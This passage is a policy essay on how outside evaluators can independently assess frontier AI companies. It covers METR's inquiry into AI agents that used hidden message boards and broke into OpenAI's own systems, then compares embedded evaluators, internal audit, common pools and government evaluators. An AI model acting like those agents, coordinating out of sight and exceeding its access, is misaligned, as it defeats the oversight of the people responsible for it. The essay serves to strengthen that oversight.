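A week after the investigation came out, Representative Greg Casar (2026) objected in a letter to Sam Altman that giving "hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access is not public release". He complained that the investigators could not examine the message boards that agents used from May, or the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. METR lists both as outside its scope. Casar demanded OpenAI's logs and the logs of Anthropic's own incidents (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses*, 2026). Publishing the full logs would let anyone check METR's work, but it could also reveal passwords and methods of attack, which is a fair reason to let a few trusted people read them instead.

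Senator Richard Blumenthal went further and accused OpenAI of dictating the terms. His letter, reproduced in his office's *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman*, relied on a New York Times report that the company had provided data on only one week. That is nearly accurate. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, but virtually all the records METR reviewed dated from 7 July or later. "Dictated" seems too strong, because six of the seven questions resembled ones METR had proposed in a post the day before the agreement. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. But three of METR's proposed topics were missing, including whether the attack was part of a broader pattern.

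The larger problem is that METR investigated the agents' actions but not OpenAI's. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, the company's own inquiry and its plans to prevent another attack. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. Casar asked how OpenAI had classified the models under its Preparedness Framework, who had classified them and when. No outsider had examined these decisions, which are the kind that a company's commercial interests are most likely to affect. OpenAI reported that it had engaged other advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, but it chose those advisers as well.

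### OpenAI's promise of employee-like access

On 12 September, Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Anthropic had just made a similar promise. Evaluators who work inside a company in this way are called embedded evaluators. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to working with outside auditors or evaluators.

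The main advantage of embedded evaluators is that they can see a model before it is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders used to test mostly the final version, shortly before release, and could not have caught the Hugging Face attack that way. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to do the work, but the point is hard to dispute because the main attacker was a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

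OpenAI announced the first projects on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo will examine whether models secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, choosing its own priorities within that run. Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models' inner workings during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

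The terms differ considerably:

| Assessor and company | People and time | Access | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at OpenAI, summer 2026 | Three people, six days | Records supplied by OpenAI; interviews with nine researchers | Could redact non-public information, except scope and terms |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Six people | "Employee-like", in Anthropic's words | Can require some redactions |
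| Apollo at OpenAI, from November | Six people, four months | Selected models and records; approved employees | Can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December | Six weeks | A handful of models, selected tests and many records | Can request redactions; no results on internal models |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

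Two of the restrictions could hide the problems that outsiders most need to know about. If an employee who is not on Apollo's approved list contacts its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Such an employee could not report a skipped test without OpenAI knowing, and OpenAI had dismissed METR's contact, Tomek Korbak, a few weeks earlier. Apollo can also include what it learns from employees in its report only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo is allowed to tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

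Transluce cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI uses, so if it found that such a model was dangerous, the public would not learn this from its report. The board's Safety and Security Committee receives the unredacted findings, but outsiders would have to trust the directors to act on them.

By early December, Apollo and OpenAI already disagreed about the assessment's scope. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI had interpreted it as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, as Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*. Apollo Research had written in its announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), that it expected to cover training, tests and use inside the company.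 Publishing the written scope would probably settle who is right.

So far, OpenAI has kept only part of its promise. Outsiders are working inside the company for weeks or months, with access to unreleased models and private records. This is far more than Apollo's three days with Astra, but less access than employees have. Mowshowitz thinks the projects may satisfy the White House Accord while falling well short of Altman's pledge, which seems right. Transluce and OpenAI intend to arrange broader access in early 2027, which will show whether the first projects were a cautious start or a substitute for what Altman pledged.

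Anthropic appears to have gone further. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR will publish its risk assessments and that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the METR team has Anthropic equipment and can use the company's internal tools. But Anthropic still selects its evaluators and can require them to leave out certain sensitive findings.

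### Four designs

Embedded evaluators are one version of the assessor that a company brings in itself. There are three main alternatives, and each gives control to somebody different:

| | Who selects the evaluator | Who pays | Who controls access | Who decides what to publish | Can the company drop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected internal audit | The board | The company | The board | The company | Only with the board's consent |
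| Company-paid assessor | Managers | The company | Managers | Depends on the contract | Yes |
| Common pool | The pool's administrators | All the companies | The pool's rules | The pool's rules | Only by leaving the pool |
| Government evaluator | The government | Taxpayers or a levy | The law | The government | No |

To protect an internal audit team like the one Gomez and colleagues propose, the board would have to control its budget and the hiring and firing of its head. Such a team could look at everything at any time. At OpenAI, it might have connected the message board that one team noticed in May with the outage that another team handled in July. An audit team would also protect evaluators from a manager with a launch date to meet. But its members would still work for the company and probably own shares in it, and the directors have a duty to the business too. Internal audit therefore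 works better against managers who hide problems from the board than against a company that hides them from the public.

An assessor that the company hires or invites can start quickly and adapt its methods to a new model. It can also lead the company to change what it writes. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating AI research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version of its report to match the updated review. But this arrangement depends on the company's continued goodwill, and the company can choose a more lenient assessor next time.

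A common pool removes that choice. Every developer would pay into a fund, and its administrators would assign the assessors, much as the researchers did in Gujarat. An assessor would gain nothing by pleasing a particular company, because that company could not rehire it or stop its pay. The scheme would probably have to be compulsory, because otherwise a developer that expected a bad result could leave. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* shows that part of this scheme is practical. METR assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single exercise, and all four gave it access to their most capable internal models. They took part voluntarily, but a company attracts attention if it refuses to join an exercise with its three main rivals.

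Government evaluators can examine what a company does not want them to see, if the law gives them that power. They are also the only one of the four types of evaluator that could take the release decision away from the company, which still has a conflict of interest in making that decision even when the evaluation is accurate.

Congress had several proposals of this kind by December 2026. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would require developers of advanced AI to submit information to a new Department of Energy programme before deploying a model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three newer proposals that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. One of them, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would place government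 evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and a developer would release about five models in that time at the rate given earlier.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also wants evaluators inside the companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposes a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". Amodei has an interest in the law, since a large company can afford rules that would burden a small competitor. But the law would also let the government stop Anthropic's own training, and a company does not usually ask for that to gain an advantage. Whether the law would remove much of the conflict depends on who appoints the evaluators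 and whether they can publish over a company's objections.

### Expertise, security and cost

The practical objection to all four designs is that few people can do the work. One group, METR, investigated OpenAI in August, moved a team into Anthropic in October and agreed to two more assessments at OpenAI in November. With so few assessors, random assignment from a pool would make little difference, and a government would have to compete with AI companies for the same staff.

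One answer is to let the company run the tests and have outsiders repeat a random sample. Suppose a company runs 50 tests and softens the results of five. If outsiders repeat ten tests at random, the chance that they include at least one of the five is about 69%. They would repeat only a fifth of the tests, and the company could not know in advance which ones. This works only if repeating a test reliably reveals that the first result was wrong, which is harder to ensure for AI than for measurements of chimney smoke. The outsiders would also need the company's complete list of tests, which an internal audit team could help verify.

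The best assessors also have some power because they are scarce. If a company dropped METR, many people would ask why, and the company would have trouble finding a replacement that outsiders trusted as much.

Security is a good reason to control where evaluators work and what they take with them, but a weaker reason to limit what they see. Transluce's staff, for example, will use OpenAI's devices in OpenAI's offices. Evaluators may need secrecy too, because a company that sees the test questions can train its model to answer them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) considers whether cryptography and special hardware could protect both sides' secrets during a test. Such methods would help more with tests of a finished model than with interviews or a review of how managers reached a decision.

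Money is less of an obstacle. METR spent $400,000 evaluating OpenAI's models, about as much as the company takes in every five minutes. A 0.1% levy on OpenAI's revenue alone would raise about $40 million a year, enough to employ 100 evaluators at $400,000 each. Delay could cost a company much more than the evaluation, but embedded evaluators can do much of their work while the model is still in training.

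### Continued access and changes of employer

METR's footnote suggests that an assessor's need for future access may be harder to address than its need for money. A legal right of access would be the most complete solution, because a company could not withdraw it after a critical report. Until assessors have that right, disclosing what companies refuse can help. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Under Dai and colleagues' model of selective disclosure, readers can then judge how much might be missing. A company can still avoid embarrassment by agreeing to a narrow scope at the start, so the assessor should also publish the scope it proposed before negotiations began.

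Assessors also move to AI companies, as Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang did when they joined OpenAI. Such moves bring people who care about safety into companies, but an assessor who hopes for a job that comes with shares worth millions may not want to offend the company offering it. OpenAI's rules for embedded assessors cover conflict disclosures and "cool off periods", which normally means a delay before an assessor can join a company or the reverse. A long delay protects independence but may discourage people from becoming assessors, a serious problem when there are already so few. Two compromises would be to bar people only from companies they have recently assessed, and to pay them during the wait.

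### Governments' own interests

Governments have secondary interests of their own. They want economic growth and an advantage over rival countries, and their armed forces and intelligence agencies want to use the same models that other officials are evaluating. An agency that finds a model is very good at breaking into computers might prefer to keep quiet about it and use the model. A government could also delay a model's release to punish a company that had criticised the government. Companies can also influence officials, as Boeing did at the aviation regulator.

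These interests differ from a company's, however, and do not always favor release. Combining evaluators with different interests is therefore safer than relying on any one of them, provided they can publish separately. If a government agency cleared a model and a nonprofit with the same access did not, the public would at least know there was a disagreement that needed explaining. This protection would be much weaker if both had to rely on records the company had selected, or if the government could stop the nonprofit from publishing.

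Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions about AI development. Under the arrangements in place in December 2026, an embedded evaluator who found that a model was dangerous could tell the company's board and publish most of the evidence, but could not stop the release.
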